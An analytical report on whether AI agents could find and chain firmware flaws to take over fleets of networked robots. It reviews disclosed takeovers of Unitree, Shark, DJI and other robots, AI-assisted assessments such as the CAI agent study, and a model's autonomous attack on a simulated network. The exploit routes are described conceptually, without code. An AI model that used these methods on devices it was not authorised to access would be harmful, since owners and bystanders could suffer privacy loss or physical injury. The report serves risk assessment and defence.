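# Could AI agents find and chain unknown firmware flaws to take control of networked robots?

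## The steps from an unknown flaw to a controlled robot

Networked robots are machines with motors and sensors that receive commands over a radio link or the internet. They include vacuum cleaners, drones, factory arms, four-legged inspection robots and a small but growing number of humanoids. All of them run software, which inevitably contains mistakes, and some of these mistakes let an outsider control the robot. For decades, only skilled people could find and exploit such mistakes. AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a terminal, now do part of that work. To go from an unknown flaw in one device to control of thousands, an agent would need several distinct abilities, and it may have only some of them.

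### Firmware and the parts of a robot

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware, from the first code at power-on to the control programs. The *firmware* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary includes a definition under which firmware typically sits in read-only memory and cannot change while it runs. Another definition covers any instructions on a device's flash memory. That one fits robots better, because their makers send out new firmware over the internet and much of it is an ordinary Linux system.

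*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps the parts of the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree with a fairly typical set of components. A low-level controller drives the motors. A main processor handles higher-level decisions, with a camera, a voice module and an obstacle-detecting radar alongside it. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 4G radios connect the robot to the outside, and developers can plug into USB and debug ports. A more powerful computer and a laser scanner for navigation connect through an internal network switch. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as "networks of networks" for this reason. The program that controls movement on the humanoid in that study, Unitree's G1, is one of 22 services on a Linux system, alongside others for voice, Bluetooth and updates.

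The owner usually steers the robot from a phone app. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 507 Android apps for robots, drones and similar devices. The app often sends commands through the cloud backend, the maker's servers, but it can also connect directly to the robot over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth where there is no internet or where delay matters. Either way, the app often stores the login secrets and builds the commands, so anyone who takes it apart can learn what a valid command looks like. Standard certificate checks are awkward without the internet, so for direct connections some developers write a fixed key into the app instead. The study's automated scan flagged 12,975 possible misuses of cryptography of various kinds, with a measured precision of about 81%, so roughly one in five was a false alarm.

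A fleet is all the devices of one make that share software, credentials or a cloud service. What an attacker learns about one device often applies to the rest.

### Flaws, exploits and access

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. NIST's *zero day attack* entry includes flaws in firmware as well as hardware and software. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* distinguishes the flaw, the method of using it, and the attack itself, which news reports tend to conflate. Once a flaw becomes public, it is called an "n-day", and attackers can still use it wherever the patch hasn't been installed. Robots are exposed to n-days too. Mayoral-Vilches found the G1 running a version of ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, that had been unsupported since May 2023.

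An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. Many real flaws never lead to an exploit, and a single flaw often gives an attacker too little access. Attackers then build an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence, each providing the access required to use the next. On a hypothetical robot, a mistake in the Bluetooth setup might let a stranger send it data, a second mistake might cause a program on the robot to run that data as code, and a third might raise the program's limited rights to root access, which is full control of the device's operating system. With root access, an attacker can read any file and replace any program, including those that send commands to the motors.

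To use the robot afterwards, the attacker needs a command channel, which carries orders to hacked devices and their replies back. Security people often call it command and control, or C2.

### Five steps

The attack has five steps: getting and reading the firmware, finding an unknown flaw, building a working exploit or exploit chain, commanding many devices, and causing a physical effect.

An attacker may only need to buy one robot to get its firmware. Huang and colleagues extracted the Go2's complete firmware through unprotected development ports, and Mayoral-Vilches copied the whole file system of a G1. Reading the firmware is harder, because makers ship machine code without the original source and sometimes encrypt parts of it. The G1's configuration files, for example, had two layers of encryption. Analysis of the robot broke the outer layer, which used the same key on every G1, but did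 not break the inner layer, which depends on each robot's hardware.

A flaw counts for the second step only if it is real, new, and within reach of an attacker who does not already control the device. Software that lists suspicious passages of code has not completed this step, because a person or another program must still separate the real flaws from the false alarms. Building the exploit then provides a clear test, because it either works on the device or fails. The exploit must also work reliably, since one that crashes the robot nine times in ten is of little use against a fleet.

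Commanding many robots is a different problem from taking over one. Most home robots sit behind a router that blocks incoming connections, so an exploit that works at close range in a laboratory may be unable to reach a robot in another city. The attacker needs either a way through the cloud backend or a wormable exploit, which can spread from one hacked device to the next without human action. The attacker must then keep the command channel working as devices switch off, update and change networks.

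Control of a robot's computer can lead directly to physical harm. *Not an Accident* (2026) cites ransomware for industrial robots as a demonstration. But the skill an attacker needs depends on the intended effect. Stopping a machine or making it fall may take one wrong command. Making a humanoid walk to a door and open it takes far more skill, because the robot's posture affects which movements are possible and which end in a collision.

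Researchers can lawfully read firmware, look for flaws and build exploits on a robot they own. Commanding a fleet means accessing other people's property, so there is bound to be less direct evidence on that step.

### Three degrees of autonomy

"AI hacked a robot" can describe very different divisions of labour. At the lowest degree of autonomy, AI explains code, suggests where to look and writes small programs, while an expert decides what to do and does it. At the middle degree, AI runs tools and pursues leads for hours, while a human chooses the targets and steps in when it gets stuck. At the highest, a person states the goal and AI does the rest alone.

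Other papers divide the scale into more levels. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) has four modes: manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and defines six, from no tools to full autonomy. That paper placed the best systems of mid-2025 at levels three and four, a judgement that is now dated. Its strictest rule is still useful. It counts a human as part of the system if they can veto its output at any point. The paper's example is XBOW, a company whose AI topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which firms pay for reports of flaws. XBOW advertised a tester that needed no human input, but its staff reviewed the findings before submitting them.

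The rule is too strict for judging feasibility. XBOW's staff did the review to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which a criminal would not have to follow. A better test is whether the attack would have failed without the person. By that test, picking a vulnerable target, supplying a password or helping an agent when it gets stuck all count as human help, but a legal check before publication does not. Help given in advance also counts, because the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, can contain a lot of human knowledge about one particular device.

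AI companies use similar distinctions to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework. One of the two ways a model can reach that framework's "Critical" level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high-level desired goal". This requires the highest degree of autonomy, and the target must also be hardened. A hardened target is patched, well configured and protected, though tests differ in what they count as hardened. A robot whose app contains a fixed key hardly qualifies, so an agent could take over such robots entirely alone and still fall well short of "Critical".

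### The arithmetic of chained steps and repeated tries

An agent has to succeed at all five steps, so if the steps are independent, its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. For illustration, an agent with a 50% chance at each step would complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while an agent with a 90% chance at each would do so about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An agent that does well on single tasks can therefore still rarely complete all five steps, and a moderate improvement on each task can greatly increase its overall chance of success.

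Repeated tries, however, raise the chance of success. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, gives the usual formula. If each try succeeds with probability p, at least one of r independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. Twenty tries at 0.1 each give about an 88% chance of at least one success. Under the two formulas combined, an agent with an even chance per try and three tries at each step completes all five steps about 51% of the time, compared with 3% if it gets only one try at each. Alternative routes help in the same way. If an attacker could come in by Bluetooth, through the app or through the cloud backend, with a 0.3 chance at each, at least one route would work about 66% of the time.

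An attacker who owns a robot can retry a failed exploit on it after a restart and some more computing, but a failed attempt on the maker's servers may set off an alarm, which may prevent another attempt.

The weak point in all these calculations is the assumption that steps and repeated tries succeed or fail independently. Suppose half of all robots are so badly built that an agent succeeds at every step, while on the other half it fails at every step. Each step still has an average success rate of 0.5, but the full chain works half the time rather than 3% of the time. The same effect lowers an attacker's chances over repeated tries. If one robot in ten has a flaw that the agent always finds, and the other nine have none it can find, twenty tries on a single robot have a 10% chance of success rather than 88%. Steps can also depend on each other because attackers reuse what they learn. Murray,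 Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that an attacker who has found a way to move from machine to machine can use it again, which makes later moves more likely to succeed.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps still gives the correct overall chance of success if each is the chance that a step works given that all earlier steps worked. Those probabilities are hard to obtain, and success rates on separate tasks are a poor substitute. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked office software subtasks, unrelated to hacking. The models completed the chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of the single-task rates predicted. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not check every intermediate step. Successful runs on the cleaner chains typically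 needed only about 14 calls to the software for the 20 nominal subtasks. An attacker, similarly, does not have to complete every step in a diagram of the attack.

Anterola and colleagues found a similar gap between an estimate and the results of actual attacks. They multiplied the estimated chances of success at each phase of a break-in at a company and got 0.084. But Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. The researchers do not explain the sevenfold difference. Part of it arises because the simulation provides a fixed way in, while the estimate includes a 0.6 chance of getting in at all. Without that factor, the estimate rises to about 0.14. Ten runs are few, but if the true success rate were 0.14, only about one in a thousand sets of ten runs would have six or more successes, so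 chance is unlikely to explain the rest. More likely, the phase estimates, which the researchers adapted from a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, do not describe this AI on this network.

A credential that works across a whole fleet changes the odds more than any correlation does, because it removes steps. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the cloud backend accepted an owner's token for nearly 7,000 DJI Romo vacuum cleaners belonging to other people. With such a token, an attacker needs no exploit chain to break into each robot, because the maker's own servers carry the commands. If the only remaining steps are getting the credential and causing an effect, a 50% chance at each gives a 25% chance of success overall. Such access does not include root and is normally limited to what the owner's app can do.

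### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report of what someone did to a real device proves that it can be done, but it seldom counts failed attempts and can understate the human's share of the work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the two sets of 40 security tasks that Murray and colleagues used. It gives success rates for comparing models, mostly on individual steps. A cyber range, an isolated copy of a network built for testing attacks, shows whether an agent can join the steps together. Anterola and colleagues think it is the best public proxy for that ability, though not a direct estimate of success against real victims. Incident reports cover attacks on real victims, but only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000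 real instances of people trying to use AI in attacks, but the number of attempts reveals little about how many worked. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a review that reported no known major public attack on a humanoid. Few humanoids were in use outside pilot projects at the time, so this is weak evidence that they were hard to attack.

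## Robot takeovers found by human researchers

Human security researchers have taken over robot vacuum cleaners, robot dogs and humanoids, often by testing machines they had bought themselves. Their results give a fair idea of how hard it would be for an AI agent to do the same. In many cases the researchers faced few defences, because neither the robot nor the maker's servers checked who was sending commands.

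### A database of disclosed flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, released a public database of known flaws affecting robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives the group's first results, from data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, such as by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require the attacker to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require prior access, such as an account on the machine.

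Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79% mostly reflects other systems. Among the robot records, 167 (65%) allow an attack over a network with no login and no action by the user. Flaws like these suit an automated attacker, which can try one robot after another without tricking anybody. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that nobody has proved this with attacks.

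These figures cover only flaws that people found and published. They can't show what share of robots is open to attack, because robots that withstand testing aren't recorded and researchers mostly test what they can afford to buy. The fix rate is also uncertain, since a maker may repair a flaw without announcing it. VicOne, a Tokyo company, helped build the database. It helps robot makers identify and manage security risks, according to The Robot Report, so it stands to gain customers if robots look weak.

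### Unitree robots at close range

Several of the best-documented takeovers involve Unitree, whose robots are cheap enough for independent researchers to buy. In September 2025 Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov published UniPwn, a Bluetooth exploit chain for the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all of which let the owner set up Wi-Fi by Bluetooth. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the hackers' group AHA!, every robot used the same secret to protect this setup. The robot then ran part of the Wi-Fi details as a command with root access, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take it over completely.

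AHA! scored the command flaw as requiring a logged-in user, but warned that the shared secret meant the login offered no protection. A database that classifies flaws individually would therefore list it as requiring a login, even though an attacker could use the full chain without one.

The UniPwn researchers completed the first three of the five steps: they read the firmware, found unknown flaws and built a working exploit. They had only an argument for the fourth step, commanding many robots. They called the flaw wormable because a hacked robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention", as quoted in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. (A botnet is a network of hacked devices under one attacker's control.) AHA! imagined an attacker walking a hacked robot towards others to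 bring them into range. Neither scenario was tested, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025, and on 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years. On 7 October, more than two weeks after the exploit became public, AHA! confirmed that recent updates still did not remove the flaw. In the meantime, every robot of the four models running current firmware was exposed.

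Two other researchers found further ways into the Go2 in seven days, working in one of their homes on a robot whose cost they had shared (Laflamme, 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*). One takeover gave root access without any login. The other hid code in a program made with the owner's phone app, and the code ran whenever someone pressed a particular button on the hand controller. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510* (2026), an attacker could also reach distant robots by sharing a malicious program in the app's marketplace, and it would run on any robot whose owner imported and started it. This route isn't wormable, because each owner has to act, but it needs no radio contact.

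Laflamme then examined the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the ordinary G1, and published the results as UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. UniBLEed describes two independent routes to root access on the computer that controls the robot's movement. One starts from a nearby network and needs no login. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists the three weaknesses that make up this route: an internal control channel open to outsiders, a key that any program on the robot could read, and a mistake in handling uploaded files.

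The other route starts over Bluetooth. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the robot accepted the first setup messages from anyone, but later steps required a key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud service supplied the key to any valid Unitree account without checking whether the account holder owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup program and send it more data than it had room for. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which gave the attacker root access.

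This attack was harder than UniPwn. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the attack's complexity as high, whereas AHA! rated UniPwn's as low. Unitree had apparently moved from one secret for all its robots to a key for each robot, which is an improvement, but its servers then disclosed the keys.

Laflamme also called the Bluetooth chain wormable and tested its spread, but only on two G1 robots in one room. The test showed that the attack can pass from one robot to another, which is more evidence for the fourth step than UniPwn provided, but it didn't show how far the attack would spread. A worm grows only if each hacked device infects more than one other on average. For a Bluetooth worm, that depends on how often robots of the same make come near each other, and few places have many G1s.

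Unitree handled UniBLEed better than UniPwn. In July 2026, before Laflamme published, it added the missing ownership check to its cloud service, which broke the demonstrated Bluetooth chain. An attacker using the same route now needs an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. On 1 September, Unitree released new firmware that reportedly blocks the chain, but Laflamme had not checked this, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Laflamme received $6,700 in rewards and praised the company's security team for its speed.

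In October 2026, thirteen months after UniPwn became public, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a new critical flaw in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks. The flaw belongs to the same class as UniPwn's command mistake, in which the robot runs text from outside as an operating-system command.

### A robot dog for soldiers

Three Spanish researchers found three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE published an advisory on the flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page and control system without a login, then watch through the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors and trigger the emergency stop.

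The other two flaws could let a modified app join a live session unnoticed and let an attacker on the local network cut off the human operator and prevent them from regaining control. An operator who sees the robot misbehave may therefore be unable to intervene from the controller.

Here the attacker can go straight to the fifth step, a physical effect. The open administration page provides the controls, so the attacker doesn't need to build an exploit or gain root access. The attack is short-range because the attacker must first join the robot's own network, and the flaws expose only one robot at a time. INCIBE reported that no solution was available.

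### Other people's vacuum cleaners

Shark robot vacuums provide stronger evidence that an attacker could command many devices. Each vacuum carries a digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the maker's cloud servers on Amazon Web Services. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and found that it could be used to command others. The servers checked which vacuum was connecting, but not which vacuums it was allowed to control. Edwin Shuttleworth, a professional tester, called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*).

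The DJI Romo token described earlier worked in much the same way, but the Shark certificate gave deeper access because Shark vacuums ran commands from the cloud as root. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 tried this only on vacuums tokay0 had bought. With one vacuum's certificate, tokay0 commanded a vacuum of a different model and obtained live video from its camera. The test therefore covered the first three steps.

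To see how far the problem extended, tokay0 watched one AWS region for 24 hours. 1,517,605 different serial numbers appeared, and 673,816 of them (44%) replied to a probe for the command feature. tokay0 did not take over any of these vacuums. A reply shows that a vacuum was online and listening, but not that it would have carried out a hostile command. If one in ten of those that replied would have done so, a single certificate could have controlled more than 67,000 machines. Certificates work only in their own region, so an attacker would have needed one from each region to reach vacuums worldwide.

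SharkNinja, the maker, received the report on 1 March 2026 and fixed the problem on 20 July, 141 days later. It made the fix entirely on its cloud backend, so owners did not have to install anything. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja had questioned whether the flaw warranted a CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues use to list known flaws. If other makers take the same view, databases of disclosed flaws will omit some of the cases that affect the most machines.

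Unitree left a similar gap to those at Shark and DJI. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes how Makris and Finisterre found a web service for Unitree's older Go1 robot dog that was open to anyone on the internet. The service showed the location of Go1 robots and, for those online, live video without a login. If the owner had not changed the default password, an attacker could also take full control of the robot.

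### Missing checks and subtle flaws

The original question implies that an attacker must find unknown flaws in firmware and chain them. The table below sorts eight of these takeovers by whether they required a coding mistake in the robot's firmware, such as the memory error in UniBLEed, as well as a missing or ineffective check on who was sending commands.

| Takeover | Missing or worthless check | Coding mistake needed | Reach |
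|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 (2025) | No login for location and video; default password for control | No | Internet |
| UniPwn (2025) | One secret for all robots | Yes | Bluetooth |
| Unitree Go2 (February 2026) | No login for sending programs to the robot | No | Nearby network |
| UniBLEed, Bluetooth route (2026) | Cloud service gave out other robots' keys | Yes | Bluetooth, with help from the cloud |
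| UniBLEed, network route (2026) | No login on an internal control channel | Yes | Nearby network |
| Shark vacuums (2026) | One vacuum's certificate could command others | No | One cloud region |
| DJI Romo (2026) | One owner's token worked for other owners' robots | No | Internet |
| Vision 60 (2026) | No login on the administration page | No | The robot's Wi-Fi |

All eight takeovers involved a missing or worthless check, which was enough on its own in five of them. These are well-publicised cases and not a random sample, so the proportion for robots in general could be quite different. Missing checks are also easier to find than memory errors, so researchers with limited time will tend to find them first, but so will attackers. An AI agent that is poor at finding subtle firmware flaws could still take over some of these robots, because noticing that a service requires no password is much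 simpler.

In the Go1, Shark and Romo cases, an outsider could reach robots in other places without any action by their owners. All three attacks went through internet services, not through an exploit that spread between robots. The takeovers that relied on firmware mistakes worked only at close range. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) similarly predicts that attackers are likely to target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. Attackers already do this in business computing, where 67% of organisations hit by cloud attacks named credential theft as a technique, according to a figure cited by Fortune (2026).

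A robot maker can close a cloud flaw for its whole fleet at once, which is a big disadvantage for an attacker. SharkNinja did this, as did Unitree when it added the ownership check. DJI patched the Romo flaw within weeks and later paid the researcher who found it $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware. A firmware flaw stays on each robot until that robot gets an update. The cloud may therefore be the easiest way to take over thousands of robots, but an attacker could lose them all within hours.

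### The same faults in 2017 and 2026

In 2017 the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen home, business and industrial robots and reported nearly 50 flaws. It grouped them into insecure communications, weak logins, poor cryptography, memory errors and privacy problems. A year later it demonstrated ransomware on SoftBank's humanoid robots NAO and Pepper. The program disrupted their work and disabled the factory reset that an owner would otherwise use to recover the machine.

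IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) compares those results with a March 2026 study that used AI for much of its analysis of three consumer robots. The 2017 faults included network services without a login, unencrypted communication and unsigned firmware updates, which the robot installs without checking that they come from its maker. IOActive had recommended encryption, logins, secure default settings and a way for outsiders to report flaws. None of the three robots in the 2026 study had any of these. The article describes the failures as an absence of basic controls and "not sophisticated zero-days", which fits most of the cases in the table.

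The comparison is a weak measure of change over time because the 2017 robots included humanoids and factory arms, while the 2026 study covered a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner from other makers. The article's author contributed to both studies, and IOActive sells security assessments. The comparison does show that new companies still ship products with faults that specialists described nine years ago, but it doesn't show that established makers have failed to improve.

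Robot makers' responses to vulnerability reports now seem to vary a lot from one maker to another, and even between two reports to the same maker. IOActive's conclusion that the industry's relationship with researchers "has not materially improved" is also too gloomy. In 2017, four of six makers replied to its reports; two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. In 2026, one of the three makers said it was not accepting vulnerability reports at all. But in the same year, Unitree and DJI both fixed serious flaws and paid the people who found them. SharkNinja also fixed its flaw, though it took much longer.

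### Industrial robots

IOActive's 2017 project included working exploits against industrial collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work beside people. Factory robots ought to be harder targets, because they cost more, their owners often employ security staff, and a mistake can be lethal. At the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, a robot restarted and killed a woman. No attacker was involved, but IOActive argues that a deliberate attack could have the same result.

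Public database entries from 2020 describe two flaws in robots made by MiR, whose wheeled machines carry goods around factories and warehouses. In one entry, GCVE (2020) describes a control dashboard with well-known default passwords, which an attacker could use to control the robot remotely. In the other, GCVE (2020) records that the internal system the robot's programs use to exchange data and commands was open on every network connection, including poorly secured wireless networks. Neither flaw was subtle, but an attacker has to reach the robot's network first, and a well-run factory keeps that network separate from the internet.

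More recent evidence comes from industrial controllers, the small computers that switch pumps, valves and motors and often run the machinery around a robot. In December 2026, *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a flaw in CODESYS, software that many makers build into such controllers. The flaw lets an attacker run code on the controller without logging in, and it affects 26 products, 13 of which had a fix. Here too the attacker needs no password, but these controllers are not robots, and the flaw bypasses a login rather than exploiting the lack of one.

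At least one manufacturer shows signs of better practice. In October 2026 Techman Robot (2026), a Taiwanese maker of robot arms, announced that it had passed an independent audit by the inspection company DEKRA against IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for industrial components. The claim comes from the company's own press release, and a certificate cannot prove that no flaws remain. But the standard requires controls such as user logins, which would rule out the simplest of the takeovers above. Techman reached level 2 of four, which covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources and general skills. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with specific knowledge of industrial systems. Level 2 would offer less assurance if AI agents gave that knowledge to attackers with few resources.

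## Security assessments of real robots done with AI

Human researchers usually got into robots through a missing or worthless check on who was sending commands. AI has since helped people find the same kind of gap in planned security assessments and in one owner's hobby project. The most direct evidence is *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, which Mayoral-Vilches and seven co-authors, mostly from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, published in March 2026. IOActive compared this study with its own results from 2017.

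### Three home robots and an agent called CAI

The researchers used CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source harness developed by Alias Robotics that lets a language model run security tools, read the results and choose what to try next. For each robot, they gave CAI only the product's name, with no manuals or earlier research. CAI looked for the robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built and tried exploits. A human operator guided the work and stepped in for safety when tests began to reach into a manufacturer's cloud backend. The study lists 38 flaws in three robots, 30 of which the researchers themselves rated critical or high.

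Nine of the flaws were in the Hookii Neomow, a self-driving lawnmower. CAI found a debugging service on the local network that gave root access without a password. It then found that the mower's disk stored a login for Hookii's cloud message server. Every Hookii mower had the same login, and the server still accepted a default administrator login. CAI used the server to list 267 connected mowers and, according to the researchers, confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The researchers do not report moving a stranger's mower, so they showed access to the fleet's controls but not a physical effect.

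An attacker who already knew the server's address could probably have skipped the mower, since the default login was enough to list and command the other mowers. According to the server's records, an outside client had also stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 MB. The researchers do not identify this client, which could have been a legitimate service or somebody who had found the same way in earlier.

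The Hypershell X, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, had 12 flaws, all rated critical or high. The evidence for them is mixed. Any Bluetooth device in range could connect without a login. Working scripts also retrieved owners' email addresses and usage histories from Hypershell's cloud backend. A password in a copy of the application's memory opened the company's support mailbox, from which a script fetched the 20 latest messages. The abstract mentions access to more than 3,300 emails, but that number is an estimate of the mailbox's size. The researchers found database passwords but did not try them on the live servers.

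The evidence that an attacker could injure the wearer is weaker. The researchers reverse-engineered the phone app and found 177 commands, including some that control the motors. They also found two suspected coding mistakes, one of which might reverse a motor setting, but they built no working exploit for either. The study reports no test in which an attack moved the exoskeleton's motors.

The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, provides the best evidence of a physical effect. It accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone, and CAI successfully tested 16 commands on it, including motor control, movement, water spray and a factory reset. The robot also accepted firmware data without checking who had made it. The researchers tested this with harmless data and do not report installing altered firmware. They also describe the most dangerous attack, switching off the suction while the robot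 is attached to a window, but do not report trying it. The attacker would have to be within about 70 metres.

The assessments did not provide evidence for all five steps of an attack on any single robot. CAI went from one mower to a fleet, but no physical effect was reported. It did produce a physical effect on the window cleaner, but only at close range and on one robot.

The total of 38 is also generous because it includes several weak entries. According to the study's list, the two suspected coding mistakes have no working exploit, and the researchers saw a third flaw, a leak of another company's product data, once and could not reproduce it. The unlocked debug port on the window cleaner is only a guess based on the chip's usual settings. Two entries concern privacy law, and another is that the window cleaner's app is easy to take apart. The flaw in the mower's outdated software had been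 public for years, which makes it an n-day, not a zero-day.

### The claim that AI has broken robot security

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ask whether AI has broken robot cybersecurity and conclude that anyone with access to the best AI tools can now find flaws in hours that used to take specialists months to find. Alias Robotics develops both CAI and a defence system for robots, and the study ends by calling for AI-run defence, so this conclusion suits the company's business.

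The evidence for "anyone" is weak. The co-authors include Laflamme, who later published UniBLEed, and Lucas Apa of IOActive. The study doesn't describe any test with beginners, or record how often the operator intervened or what the interventions contributed. The wording suggests that people did more on some robots than on others. The abstract says CAI found all 38 flaws "in an automated manner", but the exoskeleton section says "Supported by CAI, we identified 12 vulnerabilities". The method description doesn't name a language model, so it is hard to tell how much a stronger or weaker one would have changed the results.

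The claimed time saving is also uncertain. CAI took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 for experts, and the researchers report that it was three to five times faster across the three robots. They acknowledge that their times are approximate and not controlled measurements. The 33-hour estimate is also hard to reconcile with "months". It averages 11 hours per robot, yet an independent human team assessed the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. If CAI took its average of a little over two hours on that robot, it was only about twice as fast as the team. The labour saving could be larger, because a team working for five hours uses more than five hours of expert time.

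The kinds of flaw matter more than the speed. Of the 16 flaws rated critical, 15 result from a missing access check or from a password or key that was shared, left at its default or exposed. The other is that the exoskeleton accepts unsigned firmware updates. Only two entries on the list are memory or arithmetic mistakes, which usually take more skill to find and exploit, and those are the two exoskeleton flaws without a working exploit. The study therefore contains no confirmed case of an agent finding and exploiting a subtle flaw in a robot's firmware.

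Simple flaws are enough for an attacker if they give access to a fleet, and AI makes them easy to find. Few people have the skills to assess a robot, and they can't examine every model on sale. At CAI's rate, assessing 100 models would take about 230 hours of agent time, and many agents could work at once. Buying the robots might cost more than running the AI. An attacker could then target only the models with a shared password or an open server. The manufacturer Hypershell refused vulnerability reports, so some of these flaws may go unpatched for a long time.

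This reply is persuasive for cheap home robots, but how much AI adds to the danger depends on what has held attackers back so far. Agents like CAI remove a real obstacle if attackers lacked the skill, but they change little if attackers saw no profit in targeting lawnmowers, because a criminal group could already have paid for five hours of an expert team's time. The study doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. It also gives little reason to think that robots with proper logins and signed updates are now easy targets, because it didn't test any.

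### One owner and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. According to DroneXL (2026), he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers. He extracted the token that proved he owned his vacuum and built his own app. When he connected the app, roughly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

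The fault was in DJI's message broker, a server that passes messages between the vacuums and their owners' apps. Each vacuum posts messages under particular topics, and an app subscribes to the topics it needs. A well-configured broker lets owners subscribe only to their own vacuum's topics. DJI's broker checked that Azdoufal was a genuine user but not which vacuums belonged to him, so he could subscribe to every vacuum's topics at once. In nine minutes he collected more than 100,000 messages. Encryption didn't prevent this because it protected the messages only on their way to and from the server, and the server was sending them to him.

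Digitpatrox's repost *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that Azdoufal told The Verge he could also drive the vacuums and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tried this with a friend. The evidence is therefore stronger for reading data from thousands of vacuums than for controlling them, which was tried in a much smaller test, although the same missing check seems to have exposed the whole fleet.

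DJI's own servers accepted the token and carried the commands, so none of this required a firmware exploit. Tom's Hardware's *User accidentally gains control of over 6,700 robot vacuums* quotes the user as saying, "I didn't bypass, I didn't crack, brute force, whatever."

Claude Code is known to have helped him understand how the app communicated and build a replacement. That takes skill, but it is different from finding a hidden flaw, and this flaw became obvious once strangers' vacuums replied. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* and Lichtenberg both take the case as a sign that AI tools help less skilled people find and exploit flaws. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence for it because he is a software engineer. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called connected devices "horribly insecure, but we already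 knew that". The researcher tokay0 found a similar fault in Shark's servers, and the reports of that work do not mention AI. In the Romo case, AI may mainly have made a hobby project quick enough to be worth attempting.

In both the Hookii and DJI cases, the maker's message servers gave outsiders far too much access. The Hookii case exposed 267 robots and the DJI case about 7,000. That difference probably reflects how many robots each maker had online and has little to do with the skill of the person or agent who got in.

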